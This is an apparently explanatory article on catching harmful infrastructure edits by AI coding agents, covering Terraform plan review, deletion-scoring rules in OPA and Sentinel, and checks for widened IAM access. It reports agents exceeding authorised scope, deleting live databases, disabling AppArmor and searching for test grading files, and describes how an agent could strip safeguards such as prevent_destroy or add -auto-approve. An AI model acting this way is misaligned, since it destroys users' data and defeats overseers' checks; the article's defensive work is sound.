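Rates like these can go out of date within months. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, when it tested models on difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested without the safeguards it has in normal use. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra was also significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in browsing and office work, including ones that cause data loss or involve excessive access. These are a developer's tests of its own models and don't cover infrastructure work, but the fall from 48% to 0% is a good reason not to apply results from Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.6 to current models.

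*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5, on real servers and virtual machines with full administrator rights. It covered 18 combinations of agent software and model, and 12 jobs such as recovering a database or replacing a failed part of a storage system. A language model reviewed the recorded commands for dangerous actions, and the paper reports 27 flagged commands out of 16,511. In 22 of these, the agent was looking for the test's grading files or solutions. Three were destructive, including the deletion of live database copies. The other two switched off AppArmor, a Linux security system, across a seven-machine cluster to get around a problem with one of its rules.

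InfraBench's rate of about 0.03% (five dangerous commands in 16,511) is not directly comparable with UnderSpecBench's 27.0–46.3%, so the difference does not show that newer models are a thousand times safer. InfraBench's figure counts commands, while UnderSpecBench's counts runs, each of which can include dozens of commands. InfraBench's jobs also asked for a particular repair, whereas most of UnderSpecBench's prompts were deliberately vague. Gao and colleagues warn that the InfraBench figure is not a calibrated risk rate, because they cannot show that the reviewing model examined every command.

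The command review also missed some harm. In one job, the agent had to recover a damaged database using a log of recent changes. Opening the database before copying the log could erase the information needed for the recovery. Thirteen of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once. Opening a database looks like harmless investigation, so a search for obviously destructive commands would probably miss it.

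### Why the pull requests and the experiments do not conflict

In Barrak and colleagues' study of pull requests, agents looked much like people, but in one experiment agents overstepped in up to 46.3% of runs. These results are not directly comparable because the pull-request study labelled the possible effects of a change, whether or not anyone had asked for them, while the experiments compared an agent's actions with what the user had authorised.

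The pull-request study and the experiments count different things. If an engineer asks an agent to let a new reporting program read the invoice bucket, and the agent adds exactly that permission, the change would count as broadening permissions in the pull-request study but as a success in the experiments. If the engineer asks for a restart of the test server and the agent restarts the production server with a direct command, that would count as an overstep in the experiments. It would not appear in the pull-request study, because the agent never opened a pull request.

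The conditions also differ. A developer who works with an agent can discard a bad change before it reaches GitHub. In UnderSpecBench and the overeager-agent tests, no human checked the agent's actions before they took effect, and the researchers had chosen vague requests or planted traps to provoke mistakes. Their rates show how agents behave in difficult situations. They can't be converted into a rate for everyday work because nobody has measured how often real requests are that vague or how often agents have the chance to make a tempting mistake.

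No people took the tests in these experiments, so the results can't show whether agents overstep more than people do. An engineer whose manager says "delete the old one" might also guess which one to delete. On GitHub, agents and people broadened permissions at similar rates, but the researchers did not label whether each new permission was part of the task. The similar rates therefore don't show that agents keep to their instructions as well as people do.

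## Why review the plan and not only the diff?

Barrak and colleagues based their labels on diffs alone. A Terraform plan also depends on which resources already exist and which of their settings the cloud provider can change in place, so it can list a deletion where the diff contains only an addition.

Suppose a company keeps its customers' orders in a database on RDS, AWS's managed database service. The database has run for two years with unencrypted storage. A scanner, meaning a program that searches configuration files for known insecure patterns, raises a warning about this, and somebody asks an agent to fix it. The agent adds one line:

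```diff
 resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
   engine            = "postgres"
   instance_class    = "db.m5.large"
+  storage_encrypted = true
```

Scanners recommend this fix. KICS's *DB Instance Storage Not Encrypted*, a rule in an open-source scanner, rates the problem as high severity and advises setting the parameter to true. Snyk's *RDS instance is not using encrypted storage* recommends the same line but warns that the owner of an existing database will have to recreate it, either from scratch or from an encrypted copy of a snapshot. According to AWS's *Encrypting Amazon RDS resources*, RDS can encrypt a database only when creating it, so Terraform plans to delete the orders database and create an empty, encrypted one.

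### From one line to a deletion

Terraform arrives at that plan in four steps:

1. It reads the code, fills in variables, loads modules and works out how many copies of each resource the code describes. Each copy has an address, here `aws_db_instance.orders`, and a set of desired settings.
2. It looks up that address in the state, and the AWS provider asks AWS for the present settings of the database recorded there.
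3. Terraform matches the code with the state by address. An address found only in the code leads to a creation, and one found only in the state leads to a deletion. The orders database is in both.
4. The provider compares the settings. The code now asks for encryption, the real database has none, and the provider's own program treats this setting as one that cannot change in place. Terraform plans a replacement.

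Step 2 covers only resources that the state already lists. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, explain that the cloud has no central record of everything in it, so a program can query only the resources it has already been told about. If someone creates a second database by hand, it will not appear in any plan.

Step 4 depends on knowledge that is in neither the code nor the state. In *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user describes adding `storage_encrypted = true` to an existing database and finding that Terraform planned to destroy it. Another user traced this to a `ForceNew` flag on the setting in the provider's source code. OpenFabr's *Resource*, an older copy of the provider's documentation for this type of database, has the note "Forces new resource" beside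 several settings but not beside `storage_encrypted`, so an engineer or agent relying on it could have concluded that the edit was safe. A plan is more reliable on this point because Terraform runs the provider's code to make it.

The forum user had set `prevent_destroy`, which makes Terraform stop with an error if a plan would delete the resource. The error message suggested either disabling `prevent_destroy` or narrowing the plan to exclude the database. An agent trying to clear the error could follow the first suggestion and remove the safeguard.

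### The plan as data

Terraform normally prints a plan as text for people to read. A program that checks plans needs a more regular format. Running `terraform plan` with the `-out` option saves the plan to a file, and `terraform show -json` converts that file to JSON, a standard format for structured data. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* defines the fields, and OpenTofu, an open-source fork of Terraform, documents a very similar format. Shortened, the entry for the orders database would look like this:

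```json
{
  "resource_changes": [
    {
      "address": "aws_db_instance.orders",
      "change": {
        "actions": ["delete", "create"],
        "before": {
          "id": "db-EXAMPLE",
          "storage_encrypted": false,
          "deletion_protection": false,
          "skip_final_snapshot": true
        },
        "after": {
          "storage_encrypted": true,
          "deletion_protection": false,
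          "skip_final_snapshot": true
        },
        "after_unknown": { "id": true, "endpoint": true },
        "replace_paths": [["storage_encrypted"]]
      },
      "action_reason": "replace_because_cannot_update"
    }
  ]
}
```

The `resource_changes` list has an entry for every resource in the code, even those Terraform wouldn't change. These entries have the action `no-op`, so a plan that changes nothing can still be a long file.

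The most important field for a reviewer is `actions`. Besides `no-op`, it can contain `create`, `read`, `update` or `delete`, and a replacement appears as a pair. Terraform normally deletes the old resource first, which gives `["delete", "create"]`. If the code sets `create_before_destroy`, the order is `["create", "delete"]`. Creating first can prevent an outage when a web server is replaced, but it does not copy a replaced database's records to the new one. HashiCorp writes replacements as pairs so that a program can find every deletion by searching for `delete`.

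The `before` and `after` fields hold the resource's settings on either side of the change. In this example, `before` also gives a good idea of whether the orders would survive. With `skip_final_snapshot` set to true, AWS takes no final snapshot, and with `deletion_protection` set to false, it does not block the deletion. The provider's defaults, as listed by OpenFabr, are safer in that AWS takes a final snapshot, but they leave deletion protection off and delete the automated backups with the database.

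Some values don't exist until the plan is applied, such as a new database's identifier and the endpoint that programs connect to. The `after_unknown` field lists these values, and a check can't evaluate them in advance.

The last two fields explain the replacement. `replace_paths` names the setting responsible, so a reviewer can trace the deletion back to the agent's line. `action_reason` gives the general cause, which here is that the provider could not make the change in place. Other codes mean that Terraform had already marked the resource as damaged or that the user requested the replacement. HashiCorp describes these codes as display hints that may change, so a rule for blocking deletions should depend on `actions` instead.

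The JSON file can also contain passwords. Separate fields mark which values are sensitive, but the program displaying the plan has to use those fields to hide the values. A team that automatically posts plans in pull requests, or gives them to an agent, needs to hide the sensitive values first.

A reviewer who saw this entry would reject the edit and ask for a safer way to encrypt the data. AWS describes a method that involves taking a snapshot of the database, making an encrypted copy of the snapshot, and restoring a new database from the copy. The team would have to stop new orders in the meantime, or transfer them separately, because the snapshot would not include them. It could then link the restored database to `aws_db_instance.orders` in the state. The agent's original diff would have deleted every order before this migration, but afterwards its plan should contain no replacement, because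 the database would already be encrypted.

### Small diffs with large effects

Renaming a resource in the code can also delete a database. Suppose the agent changes the label `orders` to `customer_orders` to make the code clearer. Terraform matches by address, so it finds a new address with no database and an old database with no code. It plans to create one and delete the other. These are two separate entries in the plan, and the deletion has the reason `delete_because_no_resource_config`. A check that looked only for replacement pairs would miss it. The agent can prevent the deletion by adding a `moved` block, which tells Terraform that the two addresses refer to the same resource:

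```hcl
moved {
  from = aws_db_instance.orders
  to   = aws_db_instance.customer_orders
}
```

With this block, the plan has a single entry under the new address, with the old one in a field called `previous_address`.

Lists can be worse. Terraform's `count` setting creates several copies of a resource and numbers them from zero. Imagine a company that gives each customer a database in this way, from the list `["acme", "birch", "cedar"]`. Acme leaves, and the agent removes its name. Birch is now number 0 and Cedar number 1. If the customer's name is part of a setting that cannot change in place, Terraform plans the following:

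| Address | Customer before | Customer after | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| `aws_db_instance.customer[0]` | acme | birch | delete, create |
| `aws_db_instance.customer[1]` | birch | cedar | delete, create |
| `aws_db_instance.customer[2]` | cedar | none | delete |

The agent removed one word, but the plan deletes all three databases. The plan's entry for database number 2 gives the reason as `delete_because_count_index`, which means the list no longer has an item with that number. If the code used `for_each`, which labels each copy by name instead of number, Terraform would delete only Acme's database.

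A module upgrade can change settings that do not appear in the team's own files. For example, version 4.0 of the RDS module from terraform-aws-modules changed the default for `storage_encrypted` from false to true. A team that had never set this option could upgrade from version 3 with a diff that changes only the version number, and get the same replacement as in the orders example. Version 6.0 stopped generating the database password. Under the upgrade instructions, users who want to keep an existing generated password add it to their own code and then run a command to move it within the state. The command does not edit any file in the repository, so a reviewer cannot tell from the diff whether anyone ran it.

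The diff for a module version upgrade often leaves out the module's own code, so Barrak and colleagues may have undercounted the upgrades that broaden permissions.

Changing the default value of a variable has a similar effect. If an agent changes the default of `encrypt_storage` from false to true in a shared module, Terraform will plan to replace every unencrypted database that relies on the default. If the test environment sets its own value but production relies on the default, the test plan would show no changes, while applying the production plan would delete a database. Reviewers therefore need a plan for each environment that the edit can affect.

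Even an edit that appears to change nothing can force a replacement in some tools. In *Can't push updates due to Cloudformation RDS template change*, a user of the deployment service Convox describes a failed update in CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code tool. The old template left encryption unset, which meant false, and the new one explicitly set it to false. CloudFormation treated this edit as requiring a replacement of the database. The update failed only because the database had a custom name. In Terraform, the same edit should have no effect.

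### Large diffs with no effect

A large diff can also leave the infrastructure unchanged. An agent might reorganise a 900-line file into six modules, with a `moved` block for each of its 40 resources. The diff would run to well over a thousand lines, and a reviewer could spend an afternoon comparing old blocks with new ones. If the agent has done it correctly, the plan shows 0 to add, 0 to change and 0 to destroy, and each of the 40 entries is a `no-op` with a previous address. HashiCorp's *Machine-Readable UI*, which documents another output format, lists `move` as a separate action.

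For refactoring, a plan is therefore close to a direct test of whether the agent did what it was asked. Yang and colleagues used plans this way to evaluate NSync, their system that uses a language model to update Terraform code after someone has changed the infrastructure by other means. They accepted an update only if the resulting plan did nothing but bring existing resources under Terraform's management. When the model gave a resource a different name from the one in the answer key, they added `moved` blocks so that Terraform would not treat the difference as a deletion and a creation.

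### Changes that the agent did not cause

A plan shows every difference between the code and the real infrastructure, and some of those differences may have nothing to do with the agent. Staff at a large cloud provider told Yang and colleagues that engineers make changes outside Terraform to fix urgent faults, try out different performance settings, or turn on extra logging while debugging. Often nobody copies these changes into the code afterwards, so the next plan includes undoing them.

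Suppose one engineer moved the orders database to a larger machine, `db.m5.xlarge`, during a busy weekend, and another opened port 8080 in the firewall to test something. The code still specifies the smaller machine and a closed port. When the agent adds its encryption line, the plan contains three differences, only one of which the agent caused.

The JSON format has a `resource_drift` list of changes that Terraform found since it last saved the state, and a `relevant_attributes` field that helps identify which of them may have affected the plan. But reviewers can't rely on this list to tell which changes are the agent's. If someone has updated the state since the busy weekend, the state already records the larger machine, so it no longer counts as new drift, yet Terraform still plans to shrink it. Some pending changes don't come from drift. In *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*,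 a user reports that a minor edit, unrelated to the database, produced a plan to replace it. The code had always specified encryption, but the team had created the database from an unencrypted snapshot. That mismatch was probably the cause, although nobody in the thread confirmed it. The database was for development, and the team was due to set up production the following Monday.

A more dependable method is to make two plans against the same state, one for the code before the agent's edit (the base version) and one for the code with it:

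1. Make the two plans as close together in time as possible, so that nothing else changes in between.
2. Match their entries by address. An address can occasionally appear twice, when an earlier replacement left an old copy behind, so HashiCorp provides a second field, `deposed`, to tell the copies apart. For resources that the agent has moved, use the previous address.
3. Compare the contents of each matched pair. A change in both plans was already pending. A change only in the second plan comes from the edit. A change only in the first is one that the edit would cancel, for example because the agent has updated the code to accept the larger machine.

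For the encryption edit, the comparison gives this:

| Resource | Plan for the base version | Plan with the agent's edit | What the agent caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall group | Update: close port 8080 | Update: close port 8080 | Nothing |
| Orders database | Update: move to a smaller machine | Replacement: encrypted, on a smaller machine | The replacement |

The database appears in both plans, so a program that compared only the addresses would report that the agent had changed nothing. It has to compare the actions and settings too. The differences it finds are one part of the edit's effect set, the list of resource, access and exposure changes that the edit would cause. In the forum case, the plan for the base version would presumably have contained the same replacement, which would have shown that the minor edit didn't cause it.

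The reviewer still has to deal with the drift, because applying the second plan would also close the port and shrink the database. One option is to add the outside changes to the code first. NSync automates this by reading the cloud's log of API calls. On 372 test cases, it produced a correct update on the first attempt 80% of the time, compared with 49% for an ordinary Claude agent. Yang and colleagues found that an ordinary plan can mislead an agent doing this work, because the plan proposes to reverse the changes the agent is supposed to keep.

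Researchers have used plan comparison to assess AI-written code. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) had three older models repair insecure Terraform modules and compared the plans from before and after each repair. Plans were hard to obtain. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, only 38 of 96 repaired modules produced one. The others often failed because the test environment could not load a dependency.

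*TerraProbe* also generated its plans with made-up credentials and without contacting a live cloud, so Terraform had no existing resources to delete, much as at DataTalks.Club when the state was missing. Reviewers accepted as correct a repair for a scanner rule about unencrypted RDS databases. That repair is right for a new database, but on a live, unencrypted one it would cause the same kind of replacement as in the orders example. Comparing plans can reveal deletions only if both plans start from the real state.

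### What the diff shows better

A reviewer still needs the diff to understand why someone made a change. A plan might show a database moving to a larger machine, while a comment in the code explains that the move is for the November sale and that the team should reverse it in December. The JSON file includes a parsed version of the code, but it leaves out comments and the expressions in dynamic blocks, which Terraform uses to generate repeated settings.

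The diff also contains code that has not yet taken effect. Engineers often write conditions into Terraform files so that a setting applies only in production. The database in the forum thread about encryption had a condition that turned on a standby copy only in the `prod` workspace. If an agent made a mistake in the production half of such a condition, a plan for the test environment would show no change, but a careful reader of the diff could spot the error.

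Removing a safeguard can be just as hard to see in a plan. If an agent deletes the line `prevent_destroy = true`, nothing changes at AWS and the plan lists no action for the database. A later plan, perhaps for someone else's edit, can then include deleting the database. An agent can also rewrite a provisioner, a script that Terraform usually runs when it creates a resource, without the plan listing any action. The new script will run the next time Terraform creates the resource.

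Finally, a pull request can include files that Terraform never reads. An agent could add `-auto-approve` to the script that deploys the company's infrastructure, so that nobody has to confirm future changes. That edit would appear in the diff but not in the plan.

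## How can a check flag changes that destroy data or services?

A program can find the deletions in a Terraform plan by searching for the action `delete`. Deciding which deletions to block is harder, because the plan shows the same action for an idle test server and for the database with every customer's orders. Many companies write their rules for these decisions as programs that accept or reject a plan or manifest, a practice called policy as code.

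### A rule built in stages

The simplest rule flags every planned deletion, including replacements, whose action lists contain both `delete` and `create`. HashiCorp's *Import*, a guide to reading plans in the company's policy language, Sentinel, recommends comparing the whole list of actions. That suits a rule about new servers, but a rule that looks for exactly `["delete"]` misses replacements. The `Delete()` test in a plan-reading library from IBM, which owns HashiCorp, also misses them because it is true only when deletion is the sole action.

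Flagging every deletion equally would hold up a lot of ordinary work, so the next stage adds weights:

```
for each change in the plan:
    if "delete" is not among its actions:
        score = 0
    else:
        score = 1
        if its type is not on the list of stateless types:
            score = score + 3
            if no copy of the data would survive:
                score = score + 3
        if anything else depends on it:
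            score = score + 2
        if it is in production:
            score = score * 2

take the highest score in the plan:
    1 to 4       post a note on the pull request
    5 to 9       require one reviewer
    10 or more   stop until the resource's owner approves
```

The numbers are a matter of judgement, and a team should adjust them after trying the rule on its past plans. Here is the result for a plan with five changes, including the replacement of the orders database that the encryption edit caused:

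| Change | Actions | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the shop's web server | delete, create | (1 + 2) × 2 | 6 |
| Replace the orders database, which has no backup | delete, create | (1 + 3 + 3 + 2) × 2 | 18 |
| Delete a test database that a script can refill | delete | 1 + 3 | 4 |
| Allow Terraform to delete the invoice bucket with its contents | update | no deletion | 0 |
| Move the reports database to a larger machine | update | no deletion | 0 |

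The highest score is 18, so the check stops the plan. Adding the scores would work less well, because a dozen harmless deletions could raise the same alarm as losing a database.

The rule lists the stateless types instead of the stateful ones so that a new type of resource counts as holding data until someone classifies it. Servers are on the stateless list here, but a company that keeps data on its servers' own disks should take them off.

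The Terraform plan supplies only some of the facts that the rule needs. Its JSON form lists references between blocks of code, so the check can detect that the shop's server uses the address of the orders database. The plan doesn't show whether a program in another repository has the same address hardcoded. To decide what counts as production, the check should use the cloud account or a list that the agent cannot edit. A tag in the Terraform code is less reliable because the agent could change it in the same pull request.

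The hardest fact to establish is whether a copy of the data would survive. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, manual snapshots remain after a deletion, as does a final snapshot if AWS took one. AWS deletes automated backups in the same region unless someone chose to retain them, but copies in another region remain. Any read replica (a live copy that serves queries) in the same region becomes an independent database. The check has to query AWS for these copies, confirm that the plan doesn't delete them too, and assume that no copy exists if it gets no answer. AWS also advises customers who delete a database by accident to contact support immediately, because recovery might be possible for up to six days. Support staff recovered the DataTalks.Club database, but a rule shouldn't assume that they can always do so.

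### Changes that make a later loss possible

The invoice bucket scored 0 because the plan deletes nothing. But an S3 bucket has a built-in safeguard, which AWS's *rb*, the manual page for a bucket-deletion command, describes: a bucket must be completely empty, including old versions of files, before anyone can delete it. With Terraform's `force_destroy` option on, Terraform empties the bucket first, and nobody can recover the files from it afterwards. Several database settings work in a similar way:

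| Setting | Change to flag | Effect on a later deletion |
|---|---|---|
| `deletion_protection` | true to false | AWS no longer refuses it |
| `force_destroy` | false to true | The bucket's contents no longer block it |
| `skip_final_snapshot` | false to true | AWS takes no last copy of the database |
| `delete_automated_backups` | false to true | The automated backups go with the database |
| `backup_retention_period` | A lower number of days | Any backups that AWS retains expire sooner |

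The plan lists all of these as updates. A second rule can compare the `before` and `after` values and give any weakened setting 5 points, or 10 in production. The invoice bucket then scores 10, which is enough on its own to stop the plan. If Terraform can't determine the new value until the apply, the rule should treat the setting as weakened.

The rule should also check these settings on new databases, because a database may start out unprotected if an agent omits them. AWS's web console turns deletion protection on by default, but the Terraform defaults that OpenFabr lists leave it off. In GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, engineers asked to change Terraform's default for automated backups in one of the company's hosted services, so that they could restore a database if Terraform deleted it by mistake.

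### When the loss takes two pull requests

A check that examines each pull request separately can pass two changes that are dangerous together. Suppose the reports database has 35 days of automated backups, and its code configures AWS to keep them if the database is deleted. On Monday someone asks an agent to cut storage costs, and the agent lowers the backup retention period to one day. The plan shows a single update, so a check for deletions passes it.

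On Thursday another agent submits a change to delete the database. No other system depends on it, and AWS will retain the backups, so the deletion scores (1 + 3) × 2 = 8 and needs one reviewer. The reviewer approves it, thinking the company has weeks to reverse it. But AWS's *Retaining automated backups* explains that the retention settings at the time of deletion determine how long the backups last, which is now about a day. If the rule had counted the backups as missing, the score would have been 14 and the owner would have had to approve the deletion. AWS strongly suggests taking a final snapshot as well, because it does not expire with the backups.

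Some safeguards require deletion to happen in two steps. Terraform has to apply the change that turns off a database's deletion protection before it can delete the database. Likewise, `force_destroy` works only after an apply has recorded it in the state. By the time the deletion appears in a plan, the safeguard is already gone, and the reviewer may not know it existed. There may not be a second pull request, because once an agent has removed the protection, someone could delete the database with a direct API call, as happened at PocketOS.

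Flagging weakened settings solves part of this problem, because the check then raises a warning on Monday. A team can also list the protections each production resource should have, store the list where agents cannot edit it, and compare every plan with it instead of with last week's code. On Thursday, the check would then find that retention is set to one day, when the list requires 35.

Some checks run on the live database rather than on pull requests. AWS Config, a service that monitors the settings of cloud resources, has a ready-made rule called *rds-instance-deletion-protection-enabled*. When a database's configuration changes, the rule marks the database as non-compliant if deletion protection is off. It can detect a change that someone made by hand in the console, but it doesn't block deletions or check backup retention.

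### Where Terraform's own safeguard fails

Terraform's built-in safeguard is the `prevent_destroy` setting, which stopped the forum user's encryption edit with an error. It also blocks `terraform destroy`, so it could have saved the DataTalks.Club database if the code the agent ran had included it.

`prevent_destroy` protects a resource only while the line is in the code, because Terraform does not record the rule in its state, as HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* explains. If an agent removes the whole block for the orders database, it removes `prevent_destroy` as well, and Terraform plans the deletion without an error. The same happens if the agent renames the block without adding a `moved` block. The file still contains `prevent_destroy = true`, but the setting applies only to the new name, so it doesn't protect the existing database, which is recorded under the old name.

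The cloud provider enforces deletion protection, so it doesn't depend on the code in this way. AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018) says that AWS enforces it for RDS databases in the console, the command line and the API.

| | `prevent_destroy` | AWS deletion protection |
|---|---|---|
| What enforces it | Terraform, when it makes a plan | AWS, when it receives the request |
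| Blocks a direct API call | No | Yes |
| Still works after someone removes the resource's block | No | Yes |
| How an agent could remove it | Edit a file | Change the database's settings |
| Where it is available | Any Terraform resource | Only services that offer it |

AWS deletion protection blocks a deletion only during the apply, when Terraform may already have changed other resources, whereas `prevent_destroy` raises an error at the planning stage. An agent with permission to modify the database can also turn AWS's protection off, and AWS notes that this causes no outage, so the database's users wouldn't notice. It therefore makes sense to use both protections on important databases and, where possible, to deny the agent's credentials permission to modify those databases.

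HashiCorp recommends using `prevent_destroy` sparingly because it also blocks legitimate changes. It accepts only a literal true or false, which is awkward for a module that serves both production and test environments. OpenTofu removed this restriction in version 1.12.0, released in May 2026. OpenTofu's example is a variable that protects the database by default and can be set to false in a development environment. However, if an agent changes the default to false, every environment that relies on the default loses its protection.

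### Deleting a resource or ceasing to manage it

Removing a database from Terraform's control does not have to delete it. A company might want another team to take over the orders database, for example. HashiCorp's *Remove a resource from state* tells users to replace the resource's block with a `removed` block:

```hcl
removed {
  from = aws_db_instance.orders

  lifecycle {
    destroy = false
  }
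}
```

If a `removed` block sets `destroy = false`, Terraform drops the database from its state and leaves it running. HashiCorp's *removed block reference* says that Terraform destroys the resource by default, so an agent that writes `true` or omits the setting will delete a database that was meant to be handed over.

IBM's library has a separate action, `forget`, for a resource that Terraform stops managing. HashiCorp's description of the JSON plan format doesn't list it, so a rule based only on that description might miss it. A `forget` deserves a note on the pull request but usually not a block. If the resource is a database, its data is safe for now, but later plans will no longer show changes to it, and somebody still has to pay for it.

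An agent can do the same thing with the `terraform state rm` command, which changes the state without editing any code. HashiCorp's *terraform state rm command* notes that `removed` blocks let people review the removal in a normal plan. If the agent runs the command but leaves the database's block in the code, the next plan will propose creating a second database.

OpenTofu also lets users put `destroy = false` in the resource's own block. Its *Resource Behavior* page explains that OpenTofu records this option in its state, so, unlike `prevent_destroy`, it still applies after someone deletes the whole block. It stops applying if someone deletes only the `destroy = false` line. In a replacement, the option makes OpenTofu leave the old database running and create a new, empty one. No orders are lost, but the shop could start using the empty database, and a rule that checks only for `delete`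 would miss this.

### Running the rules in Open Policy Agent and Sentinel

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source program that evaluates rules written in a language called Rego. For Terraform, a user gives it a set of rules and the plan in JSON, and it returns a decision. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* includes a scoring example that approves small changes automatically. It uses these weights:

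| Resource type | Delete | Create | Modify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-scaling group (a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand) | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Single server | 10 | 1 | 1 |

OPA multiplies each weight by the number of changes of that type and adds up the results. It approves the plan if the total is below 30 and the plan doesn't touch IAM. The tutorial's first plan creates one group and one server, so it scores 10 + 1 = 11 and passes. A larger plan with three groups and one server scores 31 and fails. The example handles replacements correctly because it checks the list of actions for `delete` and `create` separately, so replacing a server scores 11.

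A team shouldn't use the example unchanged. Any resource type missing from the table adds nothing to the score, so a plan that deletes only the orders database would score 0 and pass. The IAM test checks for a resource type called exactly `aws_iam`, so it would miss Terraform's real types, which have longer names such as `aws_iam_policy`. Open Policy Agent presents the example as a tutorial and says that in practice the threshold would vary with the user. A company could set a lower threshold for agents, or supply extra data such as the Terraform state.

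Sentinel works in a similar way but runs inside HashiCorp's own products. It makes the plan available to the rule as a collection of changes, which the rule filters. This one rejects any plan that deletes or replaces an RDS database:

```
import "tfplan/v2" as tfplan

deleted_databases = filter tfplan.resource_changes as _, rc {
  rc.type is "aws_db_instance" and
  rc.change.actions contains "delete"
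}

main = rule { length(deleted_databases) is 0 }
```

HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* defines three levels that determine what happens when a plan breaks a Sentinel rule. An advisory rule only gives a warning, a soft mandatory rule stops the run unless an authorised person overrides it, and a hard mandatory rule must pass. The default is advisory, so if a team writes a rule against deletions without setting its level, the team will get warnings but the deletions will go ahead.

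Some users may be able to override even a hard mandatory rule. HashiCorp says the only way around one is to remove the policy, but its *Manage policies and policy sets in Terraform Enterprise* describes a setting that lets authorised users override every rule in a set, including hard mandatory ones. Terraform Enterprise can also run OPA rules, and people with the right permission can override the mandatory ones. An agent's account should not have permission to override rules or edit policies.

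Rules of this kind have access to little beyond the plan, so they can't easily check whether a backup exists. HashiCorp's *Introducing tfpolicy* announces a third framework, in public beta in 2026, whose rules can examine relationships between resources, look up outside information during the check, and run again after deployment. A rule could perhaps use such a lookup to confirm that a recent snapshot exists before allowing a deletion.

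### False alarms and exceptions

Many deletions are harmless. Some teams build a test environment every morning and delete it every night, and if a rule stops them each time, they will soon approve deletions without reading them. Sentinel sets the enforcement level separately from the rule, so a company can make the same rule advisory in test and mandatory in production. HashiCorp also lets administrators exclude a workspace (here, one environment with its own state) from a set of policies. An advisory rule is usually better than an exclusion, because the warnings still appear if somebody later puts real data in the test environment.

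Replacements of stateless resources cause false alarms too. The web server in the five-change plan scored 6 because other systems depend on it and Terraform would delete it before creating the new one. If the code sets `create_before_destroy`, the rule could leave out the 2 points for dependents, which would lower the score to 2. The rule should make this exception only for stateless resources.

Some resources, such as a random number that the code uses in a name, exist only in Terraform's state. According to OpenTofu, "destroying" one only removes it from the state. These resources can go on the stateless list, except for generated private keys, since the state may hold the only copy of a key.

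For deletions that the team expects regularly, it can record an exception in a file:

```yaml
- resource: aws_db_instance.test_orders
  allows: delete
  reason: A script can refill this test database
  approved_by: Priya
  expires: 2027-03-01
```

The exception covers one action on one resource, and someone has to reconsider it when it expires. The exceptions file should be in a repository that the agent cannot change. Otherwise, an agent could add an exception in one pull request and delete the database in the next.

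For a one-off deletion, it is better to override the rule for a single run. HashiCorp points out that a soft mandatory override leaves evidence that a particular person knowingly let a failed check through. The team should also record the reason and, for a stateful resource, the name of the snapshot it would restore from.

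## How can a check tell whether a cloud policy change widens access?

To tell whether a policy change widens access, a check has to compare the requests that the old and new versions of the policy allow. A program can find a planned deletion by searching for the action `delete`, but Terraform lists an edit to an IAM policy as an ordinary update, whether the edit lets one more program read a log file or opens every customer record to the public.

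Privilege widening has an exact definition in these terms: at least one request satisfies the new policy and not the old one. In other words, this formula has a solution:

```
new AND NOT old
```

Any solution is a request that the new policy allows and the old one denies, which proves that the change widens access. If there is no solution, the new policy allows nothing extra, however long the diff is.

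Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, give the example of a storage bucket called `cs240`, which holds a university exam and its answers. Everyone can read the bucket's files, except that students can't read the answers. Suppose somebody asks an agent to simplify this policy, and the agent deletes the second line:

```diff
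 allow   everyone   getObject   cs240/*
-deny    students   getObject   cs240/Answer.pdf
```

Written as formulas, the two versions are:

```
old = (action is getObject AND resource is in cs240/)
      AND NOT (principal is students AND action is getObject
               AND resource is cs240/Answer.pdf)

new = (action is getObject AND resource is in cs240/)
```

The new policy allows everything the old one did, plus whatever the deny statement blocked. The formula `new AND NOT old` therefore has exactly one solution: principal `students`, action `getObject`, resource `cs240/Answer.pdf`. Students can now read the answers, even though the diff only removes text and leaves the policy half as long.

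The reverse formula, `old AND NOT new`, finds access that the change takes away. With both formulas, a check can reach one of the four verdicts set out in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022): the new policy is wider, narrower, equivalent or incomparable. An incomparable policy allows some new requests and refuses some that were allowed before. Replacing Dana's name with Omar's in the invoice policy gives an incomparable result, but it still counts as widening because Omar can read invoices that he couldn't read before.

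### Why searching for asterisks fails

Some AWS customers check policies by searching for risky patterns, such as the asterisk, a wildcard that matches any text. In the course example, a search of the added lines finds nothing, because the agent added none. A search of the whole policy can't detect the change either, because the asterisks are the same before and after the edit.

The search also raises false alarms. Eiers and colleagues give a simplified version of the permissions behind a data breach at the bank Capital One, where an attacker took over a role that could list and read the company's storage buckets. They suggest limiting such a role to a single bucket:

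```diff
-Resource: *
+Resource: [firewall, firewall/*]
```

A pattern search for asterisks would flag an edit that reduces access from every bucket to one if the added line contains an asterisk. An asterisk in a deny statement also usually restricts access, since it blocks more requests.

Other edits widen access without adding an asterisk or deleting a statement. Backes and colleagues describe a message queue that accepts messages from anyone if the source is `mytopic`. If an agent changes the condition's operator from `ArnEquals` to `ForAllValues:ArnEquals`, anyone can send messages to the queue, even though the policy looks stricter. The new operator checks the source only if the request includes one, so a request without a source passes.

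An experiment by Eiers and colleagues shows that the type of edit poorly predicts its effect on access. They took 29 real policies from AWS's help forums and generated 546 variants using three kinds of edit that usually widen access, such as deleting conditions or replacing a list of actions with a wildcard. Their results add up to 308 variants that were wider than the original, 50 that were narrower, 32 that were incomparable and 156 that were equivalent, including some that the method left unchanged. Deleting a condition, for example, widens an allow statement but makes a deny statement block more.

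### How Zelkova compares two policies

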